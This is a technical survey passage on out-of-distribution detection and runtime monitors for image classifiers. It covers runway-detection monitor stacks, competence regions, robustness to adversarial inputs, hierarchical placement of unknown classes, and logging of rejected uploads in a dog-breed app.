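Dario and colleagues classify monitors by what each one examines. They call any monitor that uses the model's internal values or output a model-scope monitor, even if its inventors called it an OOD detector. Most published OOD detectors are model-scope monitors, and so is MonuMAI's entropy-based style gate.

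### What the stack did to the error rate

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. Dario and colleagues published the residual hazard and the availability cost for every combination of monitors. The last two columns follow from those figures by arithmetic:

| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
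|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 12.7% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD and model scope | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD and model scope | 13.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

All three monitors together cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105, at an availability cost of 0.311. But they reject 41% of the images, and the model is still wrong on 17.7% of the rest. Most of the improvement comes from answering less often. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have lowered the residual hazard to 0.120, because a rejected image can't produce an error. So about 0.015 of the 0.097 reduction comes from how the monitors choose which images to reject.

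The monitors differ in how well they pick out errors. If images were rejected at random, about 20% of them would be errors. The share is 38% for the model-scope monitor, 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. The ODD and OOD monitors each rejected only some 400 to 450 images, so their small differences from 20% could easily be due to chance.

It is debatable whether the ODD monitor's false rejections should count against it. The model was right on more than three-quarters of the images this monitor rejected, but the developers had never committed to covering those approaches. Even if those images are excluded, the other two monitors reject too much for the small improvement they bring, since they reject about a quarter of the images inside the ODD and lower the error rate there only from 19.6% to 17.7%.

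Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other. Used separately, the three monitors remove errors on 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% of images, which adds up to 12.7%. Used together, they remove errors on 9.7%. If their catches were statistically independent, they would remove about 10.2%, so they do seem to find different errors. But their false rejections accumulate in much the same way, and the team concludes that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

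The table also casts doubt on the value of the OOD monitor, the middle of the three. With only the ODD and model-scope monitors, the error rate among accepted images is 17.6%. Adding the OOD monitor rejects another 13% of all images without changing that rate, so the case for including it depends on its benefit for images that are faulty in some way.

### Corrupted images

To test that case, Dario and colleagues made fifteen corrupted copies of the test set, with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not react, and they tested only the other two. These are six of the fifteen results, as shares of all images:

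| Corruption | Errors with no monitor | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | Model scope: residual hazard | Model scope: availability cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Noise, weak | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
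| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

The OOD monitor usually removes far more errors because it rejects nearly every image. Under weak noise it rejects 99.8% of images, although the model classified about two-thirds of them correctly. It does little to separate correct predictions from errors. In weak fog, which is not in the table, it accepts 60% of images, and the error rate among those is 25.5%, slightly higher than the 24.2% without a monitor.

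The OOD monitor can also miss a change that makes the model less accurate. Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the model's error rate, but the monitor rejects 19.4% of the blurred images, compared with 19.1% of the clean ones. Presumably this blur leaves the four properties more or less within their usual ranges.

The model-scope monitor, which sorts clean images best, does worst under noise. With strong noise, the model is wrong on 82% of images, yet the monitor mostly rejects images the model gets right, so rejecting images at random would work better. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the same internal values that the noise disturbs, and they recommend removing obviously abnormal images before they reach the model and its monitor.

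They accept the OOD monitor's high rejection rate on corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. This overlooks the clean images it wrongly rejects, which are a larger share of the total. If 1 image in 100 had weak noise, wrongly rejected noisy images would make up 0.7% of all images, and wrongly rejected clean ones 14.9%.

Every image in both tests contains a runway, so the experiments cover changes in appearance but not new content. A public app would also receive images that don't contain the subject it was built for, and there is no particular reason to expect a check on brightness and edges to reject them.

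### Errors or unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues would have predicted the OOD monitor's poor performance on clean images. They argue that a monitor should catch wrong answers, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. Rejecting an unfamiliar image that the model classifies correctly loses a correct answer for no benefit, while accepting a familiar image that it misclassifies does harm. Researchers evaluating a monitor have labelled test images and can count the model's errors directly, so they have little need for a proxy.

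Besides simulating a perfect OOD detector, they compared six real monitors in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of OOD images with two network designs. Nine of the sets contained new classes, nine had familiar classes with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and nine had images made to deceive. They compared each pair of monitors on detecting OOD images and on detecting errors, and the two comparisons gave different results. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes in the same way as the runway system's last monitor, clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out for OOD images. A developer who chose from an OOD ranking could therefore pass over the monitor that catches the most errors.

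For the monitors that need a threshold, the team used the threshold that gave the best F1 score. Finding it takes labels that an operator wouldn't have, so these monitors would probably do worse in service.

The same reasoning led to a small improvement in monitors, which is to fit them only to training images that the model classifies correctly. Developers usually include the misclassified images too, which teaches the monitor to accept some errors. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out raised the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. Dario and colleagues adopted this method for their runway monitor.

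*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) supports the distinction, citing several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did relatively poorly at detecting a model's failures.

The opposing case is precautionary. Dario and colleagues hold that a model should not be trusted in conditions where it saw little or no training data, even if its answer happens to be right. A monitor that looks only at the input also keeps working when something disrupts the model, as the noise test showed. To show that a monitor catches errors, developers need labelled images from the conditions that cause them, and they have none for conditions nobody foresaw. They can at least apply a rule against unfamiliar images without estimating how the model performs on them.

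That rule still needs a detector that recognises unfamiliar inputs, and one such detector missed the frosted blur. Li and colleagues report that the problem they identify in detectors based on confidence or feature distance remains even with larger models, more data, hybrid scores or outlier exposure. Generative models, which try to learn directly how common an image is, also have limitations.

The two sides agree that a monitor should reject new classes, but disagree about familiar breeds in unfamiliar conditions and ordinary pictures that the classifier gets wrong. In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) want a system to accept whatever the model recognises correctly, and to reject both its errors on altered images and all new classes. Because improving one kind of rejection may worsen another, they train a small add-on module for each kind and combine the modules. *From Misclassifications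 to Outliers* (2026) criticises most current metrics for still scoring the detection of errors and outliers separately.

The choice of target probably depends on what happens after a refusal. If the dog app correctly names a beagle in a strangely lit photograph, the user benefits and taking the risk has hurt nobody. The argument for refusing odd images is stronger in a landing aircraft, provided the crew has another way to find the runway.

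### Competence regions

A middle course is to use an OOD score but judge it by the errors it prevents. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested this on a large scale in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*. Domain generalisation means training a model on several kinds of images and using it on another. One of their datasets, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. A model trained on three of these kinds has never seen the fourth, so almost every image of that kind is OOD, and a strict OOD gate would reject them all.

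They treat the score *s*(*x*) as a measure of incompetence and accept an image only if the score is at or below a threshold α. The images that pass form the competence region:

{*x* : *s*(*x*) ≤ α}

A score is useful only if accuracy inside the region falls steadily as α rises and the region grows. If accuracy didn't fall, a low score would not indicate that the model could handle the input.

The team ran 2,592 experiments, one for each combination of nine classifiers, nine scores and 32 tasks from six collections. In the main comparison, they set α so that 95% of familiar validation images passed. The table shows the median results for two scores. Deep-KNN measures how far an image is from the nearest training images in the model's feature space, and softmax is the highest percentage the model assigns to any class.

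| Collection | Deep-KNN: accuracy gain (points) | Deep-KNN: coverage of the new domain | Softmax: accuracy gain (points) | Softmax: coverage of the new domain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS | 11 | 66% | 7 | 84% |
| OfficeHome | 8 | 82% | 8 | 84% |
| VLCS | 2 | 87% | 2 | 93% |
| Terra Incognita | 32 | 37% | 4 | 85% |
| DomainNet | 4 | 85% | 3 | 94% |
| SVIRO | 4 | 28% | 4 | 60% |

These scores work better than the runway monitors for selecting which images to reject. On PACS, Deep-KNN rejects about a third of the images and raises accuracy by 11 points, while the runway stack rejected 41% and gained 2.5 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks are very different.

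No single score works best on every dataset. On Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from cameras at different places, Deep-KNN greatly improves the results of a model that does badly at a new site, but it accepts little more than a third of the images. On SVIRO, a set of simulated car interiors, softmax achieves the same gain with twice the coverage. Results also vary widely within a dataset. Deep-KNN's gain on Terra Incognita ranged from 12 to 51 points across most of the experiments.

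In most collections, accuracy inside the region stayed below the model's accuracy on familiar images. With Deep-KNN, the typical shortfall was 13 percentage points on OfficeHome and 8 on Terra Incognita. An operator who sets the usual 95% threshold therefore can't promise the accuracy the model has on familiar images, and can't measure the shortfall without labels from the new domain.

Müller and colleagues instead tried to set the threshold to achieve a chosen accuracy. They used familiar images to learn how the chance of an error depends on the score, and assumed the same relationship would hold in the new domain. With ViM, a score that combines features and outputs, accuracy on the accepted images mostly reached the level seen on familiar images, but the filter accepted few images. With a score based on outputs alone, it accepted more, but accuracy often missed the target. They call the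 approach tentative.

They also mixed in images of unknown classes, up to a quarter of the test set. ViM's advantage grew as the share of unknown classes rose, while scores based only on outputs benefited less. A developer who expects only familiar breeds in new surroundings could use either type of score, but one who also expects unlisted breeds has reason to prefer a score based on features.

Inside the competence region, none of the training methods designed to cope with new domains produced a classifier that was reliably more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way.

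### Domain feature collapse

Feature-based scores work only if the features contain the relevant information. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training tends to remove the information a system needs to recognise pictures from outside its domain.

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell diseases apart on X-rays. Every training image is an X-ray, so the features that distinguish X-rays from other images don't help to separate one disease from another, and the network can discard them. It may then be unable to detect that a new image isn't an X-ray. The dog app has the same problem, since evidence that a picture shows an animal doesn't help to distinguish a beagle from a harrier.

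The formal argument uses mutual information, written *I*(*a*; *b*), which measures how much *a* reveals about *b* and is zero when it reveals nothing. Let *x* be the image, *z* the network's internal representation of it, and *y* the label. In an idealised account, training minimises

*I*(*x*; *z*) − β × *I*(*z*; *y*)

The first term penalises the network for keeping information about the image, and the second rewards it for keeping information about the label. β sets the balance between them. Yang and colleagues divide the image into features that determine its class and features that mark its domain (*x*d), and assume that the two are independent. Keeping any information about *x*d then raises the first term without improving the second, so the best representation *z* keeps none, and *I*(*x*d; *z*) = 0.

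They call the collapse inevitable, but their proof covers only a network that compresses perfectly, and they acknowledge that real networks may not. For partial compression they rely on Fano's inequality, which implies that if *z* retains little information about the domain, any method of reading the domain from *z* must often be wrong. Their experiments measure how well detectors perform, not how much domain information *z* retains, and they concede that a detector could fail by using that information badly.

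They trained networks on eleven single-domain collections, including butterflies, satellite images, food, rocks and slides of colon tissue. A third of the classes in each were withheld to serve as outsiders from the same domain. Outsiders from other domains included handwritten digits, textures, ordinary photographs and chest X-rays. The figures below are FPR@95 (here, the share of good pictures rejected), averaged over every collection except rocks:

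| Network and detector | Outsiders from the same domain | Outsiders from other domains |
|---|---:|---:|
| DinoV2, left as it was, with nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DinoV2, retrained on the collection, with nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| The same, with a domain filter in front | 65.2% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-50, retrained, with softmax | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, retrained, with nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
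| The same, with a domain filter in front | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the theory. DinoV2, an image network pretrained on a large and varied collection, separates the domains almost perfectly without retraining. After retraining on a single domain, the same network with the same kind of detector rejects 25% of good pictures to catch 95% of those from other domains. Retraining does make it better at spotting new classes within the domain.

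The domain filter uses both the original and the retrained features. The original DinoV2 measures how far each new picture is from the training pictures, with a threshold that 99% of the training pictures pass. A detector built on the retrained classifier then checks the new pictures that pass. MonuMAI's far-world gate also uses a separate pretrained network, and these results are a good reason not to build that gate on the style classifier.

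The filter can't help with new classes from the same domain, because those pictures belong to the domain. Catching 95% of them would mean rejecting around 60% of good pictures, with or without the filter. The filter also rejects about 1% of familiar pictures by design.

A few odd training pictures can make the threshold too loose. The rock collection included a marble countertop, and outliers like this raised the permitted distance to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for the colon slides. With nearest neighbours as the second stage, FPR@95 for foreign outsiders on rocks was still 52.5%, compared with 61.8% with no filter. Letting 98% of training pictures pass instead of 99% reduced FPR@95 to 27.9%. Developers could also check the most distant training pictures and remove those that don't belong.

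Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results. Yang and colleagues say that the filter brought a significant improvement in every case, but in front of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread of each class, it lowered the ResNet-50 average only from 16.2% to 11.8%. The abstract gives an FPR@95 of 53% for handwritten digits sent to a medical classifier, but in the detailed results for the colon slides, 53% is the softmax average over eight outside collections, and the softmax figure for digits is 38%. To show that detectors fail even on nearby domains, Yang and colleagues cite ReAct, a method that rejected 41% of colon slides in order to catch chest X-rays, but plain softmax rejected only 3.3% without any filter.

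### Inputs made to deceive

The outsiders so far have been accidental, but a person can also alter one so that it passes the detector. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested detectors that caught close to 85% of unaltered outsiders and found that they missed up to 99.8% of deliberately altered ones. In the main tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but the team also deceived a commercial content-moderation service without access to its internals.

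Existing defences had concentrated on altered pictures of known classes. Deceptive pictures from outside those classes got past some of these defences up to four times as often as deceptive pictures of known classes did. Including a small number of deceptive outside pictures in training helped, even against those from sources not used in training.

*HALO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a toy problem that has two known classes and two outside regions, arranged so that a perfect solution exists. Making the classifier resistant to deceptive inputs did not make its OOD detection resistant to them. That required training on deceptive versions of both the known and the outside examples.

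Even detectors trained to resist deception perform much worse under attack. *RODEO* (2025) tests one such detector on CIFAR-10, treating one class at a time as familiar. The detector's average AUROC fell from 0.874 on ordinary images to 0.693 under the strongest attack. With cats as the familiar class, it fell from 0.740 to 0.536, close to guessing. Against an attacker who couldn't see inside the model, the average was still 0.856. That result is somewhat reassuring for an app that runs its gates on a server, but less so for one that installs them on users' phones, where an attacker can inspect them.

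The problem was still open in May 2026, when Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio described current detectors as highly susceptible to deception (*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*). They point out that an attacker can get an out-of-distribution image accepted or get a legitimate image rejected, which could deny other people the service. Two earlier methods that, like theirs, perturb the image before scoring it resist one of these attacks but remain vulnerable to the other.

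The ROSS detector makes many copies of each picture, adds random noise to each copy, and scores them all. It takes the median score, which a few extreme values can't move far, and measures how much the scores vary, because unfamiliar pictures tend to have less stable scores. A stable score earns a bonus only if the median is above the level that 95% of familiar pictures reach. Without this condition, a picture with consistently low scores would also earn the bonus.

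Stoica and colleagues report gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods under attack. Stronger noise increases protection but worsens detection of ordinary outsiders, so operators have to decide how much deception they expect. One of the paper's illustrations uses 25 copies, which take about 25 times as much computation to score as one.

All these results concern single detectors, so they leave open whether a cascade is harder to deceive, as Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues suggest.

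## Experiments on identifying what kind of input was rejected

An app that identifies dog breeds may reject a blurred photo of a spaniel and a sharp photo of an unlisted breed at the same check, with the same score, but only the spaniel's owner should take another photo. If the app confuses the two cases, the other user keeps photographing a dog that the app will never recognise, and blurred photos of spaniels collect among the candidates for a new class.

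### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the app knows only three breeds, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% for both pictures. One picture is too blurred to show the details that separate the breeds, and the dog in the other has some features of each. The entropy is about 1.09 for both, so any rule that uses only entropy must treat the pictures alike. Measuring sharpness would distinguish them.

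More elaborate scores also fail to separate appearance from content. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) collected 31,807 images that resemble the usual thousand-class ImageNet in style but come from 637 classes missing from it. It compared these with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unfamiliar forms such as paintings, and used a separate network to measure how far each image was from the nearest ordinary one. At similar distances, recent detectors reacted more strongly to the known classes in unfamiliar forms than to the new classes. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged, but the picture's ranking against the new-class images fell by 38% under one detector and 40% under another.

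The scores do respond to content. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest to the largest changes in content, and they worked best when appearance changed little. Far-OOD benchmark collections, as *COOkeD* (2025) defines them, differ from the training data in both appearance and content, so a detector can do well on them by reacting mainly to appearance.

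A picture can also show an unknown object under changed conditions. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests streams in which the same change, such as different weather, affects pictures of both known and unknown objects. Detectors that compare new pictures with the training distribution fell to an AUROC of around 0.5, no better than guessing. A method that adapts to the incoming stream scored at least 9 percentage points higher than existing methods, but its output only separates known from unknown objects.

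Even "changed appearance" may be too broad a label. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to distinguish kinds of changed appearance because they carry different risks and call for different remedies. Software may be able to clean up a noisy picture, for example, but can't restore a dog's head that the user left out of the frame.

### Placing an unknown in a hierarchy

A hierarchy of classes allows partial answers such as "dog, breed unknown". *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed placing each unknown object in the most specific category that still fits. Its categories came from WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that a beagle is a kind of hound.

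Their top-down method starts at the root of the tree. At each category, a classifier chooses among the branches below, and the search stops when the classifier gives those branches nearly equal percentages. If the animal classifier gives "dog" a high percentage but the dog classifier gives every breed about the same percentage, the method labels the picture "dog". Developers train each classifier to give its branches equal percentages for pictures from other parts of the tree. An early mistake sends the picture down the wrong branch, and later classifiers can't correct it.

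The alternative is a single classifier with an extra "unknown" class for every category. Since there are no pictures of unknowns to train on, the developers temporarily remove parts of the tree. Beagle pictures serve as examples of "unknown hound" when the beagle class is removed, and of "unknown dog" when all hounds are removed. Lee and colleagues got their best results by feeding the top-down percentages into this classifier.

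They counted a placement as correct only if it was in the closest category. A system can improve that score by calling more pictures unknown, so they adjusted every method until it named 50% of pictures of known classes correctly. On ImageNet, which had about 16,000 unknown classes and 396 categories, the combined method then placed 18.8% of unknowns correctly, compared with 10.9% for an earlier method that they adapted as a baseline. The figures were 53.6% and 36.8% on a collection with ten unknown kinds of animal, and 43.3% and 40.4% on one with fifty unknown kinds of bird. Few users would accept a breed app that was right about known breeds only half the time, so these results are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting performance in use.

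*ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) trains a separate network for each level of the tree. For example, one network learns to separate dogs from cats, and another learns to separate breeds. A dog of an unlisted breed may have the ears and tail that the first network uses to recognise dogs, but lack the markings that the second uses to tell breeds apart.

For each category, ProHOC adds up the percentages that the lower network gives to the classes inside it, which gives a sum *S*. *H* is the entropy of those percentages, rescaled to add up to 100%. The uncertainty is *s* = *H* + 1 − *S*, and the chance that a member of the category belongs to an unknown class is *s* / (*s* + *S*). Suppose the upper network gives 95% to "dog", while the lower network gives 30% to beagle, 25% each to harrier and husky, and 20% to various cats. Then *S* is 0.8, *H* is about 1.09 and *s* is about 1.29,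 so if the picture shows a dog, there is a 62% chance that its breed is unknown. Multiplying by 95% gives 59% for "dog, breed unknown", against 14% for "beagle". ProHOC then picks the answer with the fewest expected steps through the tree to the correct one.

The tests used everyday objects from ImageNet, plant and animal species from iNaturalist, and aircraft sorted by manufacturer, family and variant. Each class counts equally in these results:

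| Collection | Known classes correct, ordinary classifier | Known classes correct, ProHOC | Unknowns placed exactly, ProHOC | Average steps from the right place for unknowns: ordinary classifier → ProHOC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet subset | 79.7% | 62.5% | 30.3% | 2.12 → 1.45 |
| Species | 72.4% | 57.7% | 35.6% | 2.23 → 1.10 |
| Aircraft | 84.7% | 78.0% | 22.7% | 2.00 → 1.21 |

ProHOC placed unknowns closer to the right category, but it chose the exact category at most about a third of the time and lost 7 to 17 percentage points on known classes. With an extra check at the root of the aircraft tree, it also recognised 78% to 94% of images from three unrelated collections as outside the tree.

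Many of the inexact placements are vague but true. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) examined the species that ProHOC had placed in a general category. The category was the right one or one above it in 59.2% of cases, and exactly one step too general in 39.9%. ProHOC's confidence in such a placement did not track its accuracy. The total probability of the category and everything beneath it was a much better guide. An operator should therefore trust "some kind of hound, 95%" more than "hound of an unknown breed, 95%".

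They also found it hard to distinguish unknown classes from known classes that the model classified with low confidence. An image labelled "dog, breed unknown" may therefore still be a blurred photo of a breed the model was trained on, such as a spaniel.

Unlabelled pictures can improve placement. With 20 labelled pictures per species and a large unlabelled collection, a new method averaged 0.69 steps from the right answer, about the same as the 0.71 for ProHOC trained on every label. During training, unknowns tended to be placed in categories that were too specific, so the method stops assigning pictures to a category after the first wave. The unlabelled pictures contained the same unknown species as the test, which may make the method look better than it is.

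*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) uses a class hierarchy to give a broader answer when known classes are hard to tell apart. Its Climbing rule starts at the most likely class and moves up the hierarchy until the total probability of the classes under the current node reaches a threshold. If a model gives 33% to each of three malignant tumour types, it can report "malignant" with 99% confidence, whereas a model with an ordinary confidence threshold might give no answer.

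An answer counts as correct if it is the true class or any category above it. Coverage here measures how specific an answer is, so that vague answers are penalised. It equals 1 − ln *n* / ln *N*, where *n* is the number of classes under the answer and *N* is the number in the whole tree. In the fifty-breed app, a breed scores 1, a group of ten breeds scores 0.41, and "dog" scores 0 because it rules out none of the breeds.

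Across 1,115 ImageNet models, the Climbing rule improved the overall trade-off between errors and coverage by 15% on average compared with refusing outright. Thresholds for a chosen accuracy were also set using 5,000 labelled pictures. With a 95% target, the models missed it by only 0.02 percentage points on average, at a coverage of 0.76. With a 99% target, coverage fell to 0.40.

The guarantee behind those thresholds holds only if new pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones, and Goren and colleagues tested only known classes. If the tree contains only dog breeds, the most general label the Climbing rule can give a car is "dog". Adding up percentages from the lowest level can also work badly for unknown members of a category. In the ProHOC experiments, this method identified the right category for 50.3% of unknown aircraft, compared with 67.3% for a network trained at that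 level. The gap was under 3 percentage points on the other two collections.

A badly designed tree causes errors that better networks may not fix. One ImageNet tree listed laptops under portable computers and put keyboards nine steps away, under electronic equipment. Wallin and colleagues rearranged such branches before testing ProHOC, so their ImageNet results are for the corrected tree. They don't expect inputs to be placed correctly when the members of a category share no visible features. For example, kennel clubs group the pug with the Chihuahua, and an unlisted breed from that group might resemble neither.

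A category also needs at least two known branches. If "dog" is the only known canine, the training pictures for "canine" and "dog" are identical, so Lee and colleagues merge such categories. To place a wolf at "canine, kind unknown", the app's developers would have to add another canine, such as the fox, to the known classes.

### Naming the broken rule

People can state some facts about the known classes in advance, such as that German stop signs are red octagons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) uses such facts to check whether the predictions of several networks are consistent. For traffic signs, separate networks predict the type, colour and shape. The rules allow 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations, one for each type of sign. The system rejects any other combination and can report the contradiction. If the combination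 is allowed, the system decides using the average uncertainty of the networks. An extended version adds a network that checks whether the image shows a sign.

Four images show how this works:

- An unrelated image got the label "priority road" with 100% confidence. The other networks found a red square, but that sign is yellow.
- The type network took a partly covered known sign for "keep right", with 96% confidence. The others correctly found a yellow square, which contradicts the label because "keep right" is a blue circle.
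- Another unrelated image was consistent with a priority sign in colour and shape, but the extra network found no sign in it.
- A fourth image, also unrelated, looked like a blue circle and got the label "keep left". The extra network took it for a sign too, so the system accepted it.

An OOD benchmark counts the second rejection as a mistake, although it stopped a wrong answer.

The team also tested primates, with rules such as "every gibbon is an ape", and fruit, with rules about colour. These are AUROCs, without the extra network:

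| Collection | Softmax | Several networks, no rules | Several networks with rules | ViM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic signs | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.970 |
| Primates | 0.950 | 0.959 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Fruit | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

The rules slightly improve detection for signs and fruit but worsen it for primates. For signs, most of the gain over softmax comes from using several networks. Used alone, the rules reached only 0.86 for signs, 0.74 for primates and 0.75 for fruit. An input from outside the domain gets no explanation if it breaks no rule. Kirchheim and colleagues measured detection, so it is unknown how often the reported contradiction is the real problem.

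The primate system has eight networks that must agree, and their errors add up as they do for gates in a cascade, so adding networks and rules tends to make such a system reject too much. A wrong rule can also cause false rejections. For example, "Dalmatians have spots" would exclude newborn puppies, which are plain white. The log would at least record which rule rejected them, and a developer could correct it without retraining anything.

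*Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) adds detectors to a trained classifier. Without written rules, the detectors learn patterns that recur in the training pictures, such as the wheels of cars. In one version, each class has four or six patterns. For a new picture, the system scores the match to each pattern of the predicted class and averages the scores. A match equal to the training average scores 50%, and a match one unit of spread below it scores 27%.

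The system can show training images of the expected patterns for comparison. A reviewer might see a beagle's ear from the training set beside the part of the new picture where an ear is missing, but would have to work out whether blur, a hand or a different breed was responsible. If the classifier has chosen the wrong class, the detectors look for the wrong patterns. Xu-Darme and colleagues report that the system performed detection about as well as existing methods on image collections that included birds and cars. They also distorted images in steps and checked whether confidence fell steadily as the distortion grew, which tests the confidence score but doesn't identify the distortion.

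### Describing the reject in words

A vision-language model could describe rejected inputs without a tree or a list of facts about each class. The operators would send it the picture and a list of possible reasons for the rejection, then store the reason it chose with a short description. A description such as "a wolf standing in snow" is more helpful to someone reading the log than an entropy of 3.2.

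The evidence that such descriptions would be accurate is indirect. *COOkeD* adds CLIP to an ensemble of detectors, but the ensemble outputs a score, which can't distinguish the blurred spaniel from the unlisted breed either. Ünal and colleagues ran a closer test by asking models to name road conditions, but even the best models missed more than a quarter of them, and the photographs were not ones a classifier had already rejected. Rejected images are probably harder to describe, since many are blurred or odd.

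For known classes, training on labelled examples seems to work better than relying on text. Goren and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP models with versions that had an extra layer trained on ImageNet. On average, the trained versions did 45% better on the trade-off between errors and specificity.

The list of reasons can be wrong in the same way as a tree. If it has no entry for drawings, the model may label a drawing of a dog "unlisted breed". The list should also include "nothing wrong with this picture", because some rejected pictures are sharp photographs of known breeds, and a list of only faults would push the model to report a fault that isn't there. Whatever the list contains, the model is given the picture but not the gate's calculation, so its description can't explain why the gate rejected the picture.

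### Five rejects and their record

Suppose the dog app has rejected the digit, the car, the wolf, the blurred spaniel and the unlisted breed. The developers have added foxes to the tree and written rules about sharpness and coats. These are labels that each kind of method might plausibly attach:

| Picture | Hierarchy | Rules | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Outside the tree | Not a colour photograph | Handwritten number 7 |
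| Car | Outside the tree | No animal found | Red car in a car park |
| Wolf | Canine, kind unknown | Labelled "husky", but no dog found | Husky in snow |
| Blurred spaniel | Dog, breed unknown | Sharpness below the limit | Blurred dog with long ears |
| Unlisted breed | Dog, breed unknown | Labelled "beagle", but the coat is long | Brown and white dog on grass |

The hierarchy gives the last two inputs the same label, which is correct but too coarse to tell them apart. The sharpness rule separates them because someone anticipated blur. A short-haired unlisted breed might not break any rule. The vision-language model mistakes the wolf for a husky, which would mislead a user who received that description as an answer.

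Because any of these labels may be wrong, an operator should store them as proposals beside the facts of the rejection. For the spaniel, the record might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Original upload, and the crop that the gate received |
| Gate | Breed gate |
| Score | Entropy of 3.2 |
| Threshold | 2.9 |
| Model version | Breed network 7 |
| Proposed reason | "Dog, breed unknown" (hierarchy) |
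| Later human verdict | Listed breed, blurred |

The operators need the original upload because the app's own cropping or compression may have spoiled a good picture. With the score and threshold, they can work out that a threshold of 3.3 would have let the spaniel through. They also need the model version because retraining may change the picture's score. If they aren't allowed to keep users' pictures, a reviewer has to judge each one before they delete it.

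### The gate and the reason

The software records which gate rejected an image, but identifying the reason requires judging the image itself. The gate and the reason can differ because a gate makes mistakes, because blur can cause a failure anywhere in the cascade, or because the order of the gates determines which one checks the image first. The MonuMAI demonstration followed six images whose contents were already known. For public uploads, a person has to inspect the images to identify why they were rejected.

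In the primate experiment, the classifier named the wrong species for 46.8% of the known primates that the system rejected as OOD, compared with 18.6% of known primates overall. For nearly half of these rejects, "the classifier is wrong" would have been a better reason for rejection than "unfamiliar input".

An operator can measure the difference by drawing a random sample from each gate's rejects and asking people who know dogs to judge them without seeing the gate, score or proposed reason. Suppose the animal gate rejected 9,000 pictures last month and the breed gate 1,000, and reviewers check 100 from each:

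| Reviewer's verdict | Animal gate | Breed gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No animal | 84 | 2 |
| Animal, but not a dog | 3 | 8 |
| Unlisted breed | 2 | 45 |
| Listed breed, poor picture | 9 | 30 |
| Listed breed, good picture | 2 | 15 |

The gate's name matches the reason for rejection in 84% of the animal gate's rejects and 45% of the breed gate's. The animal gate rejects nine times as many pictures as the breed gate, so the overall match rate is about 80%.

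The animal gate rejects about 810 poor pictures of listed breeds, compared with about 300 at the breed gate, where they make up 30% of rejects. Most of the users who should be asked for a sharper photograph are therefore told that their dog is not an animal. The 810 is a rough estimate from only nine pictures, and the true number could be from about 400 to 1,500. Checking more of the animal gate's rejects would narrow that range.

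Reviewers can use the same sample to check the proposed reasons for rejection. If they find that 40 of 100 pictures marked "dog, breed unknown" show listed breeds, the app shouldn't tell users who get that label that it doesn't cover their dog. The sample contains only rejected pictures, so the operators need a separate sample of answered pictures to find outsiders that the cascade accepted.

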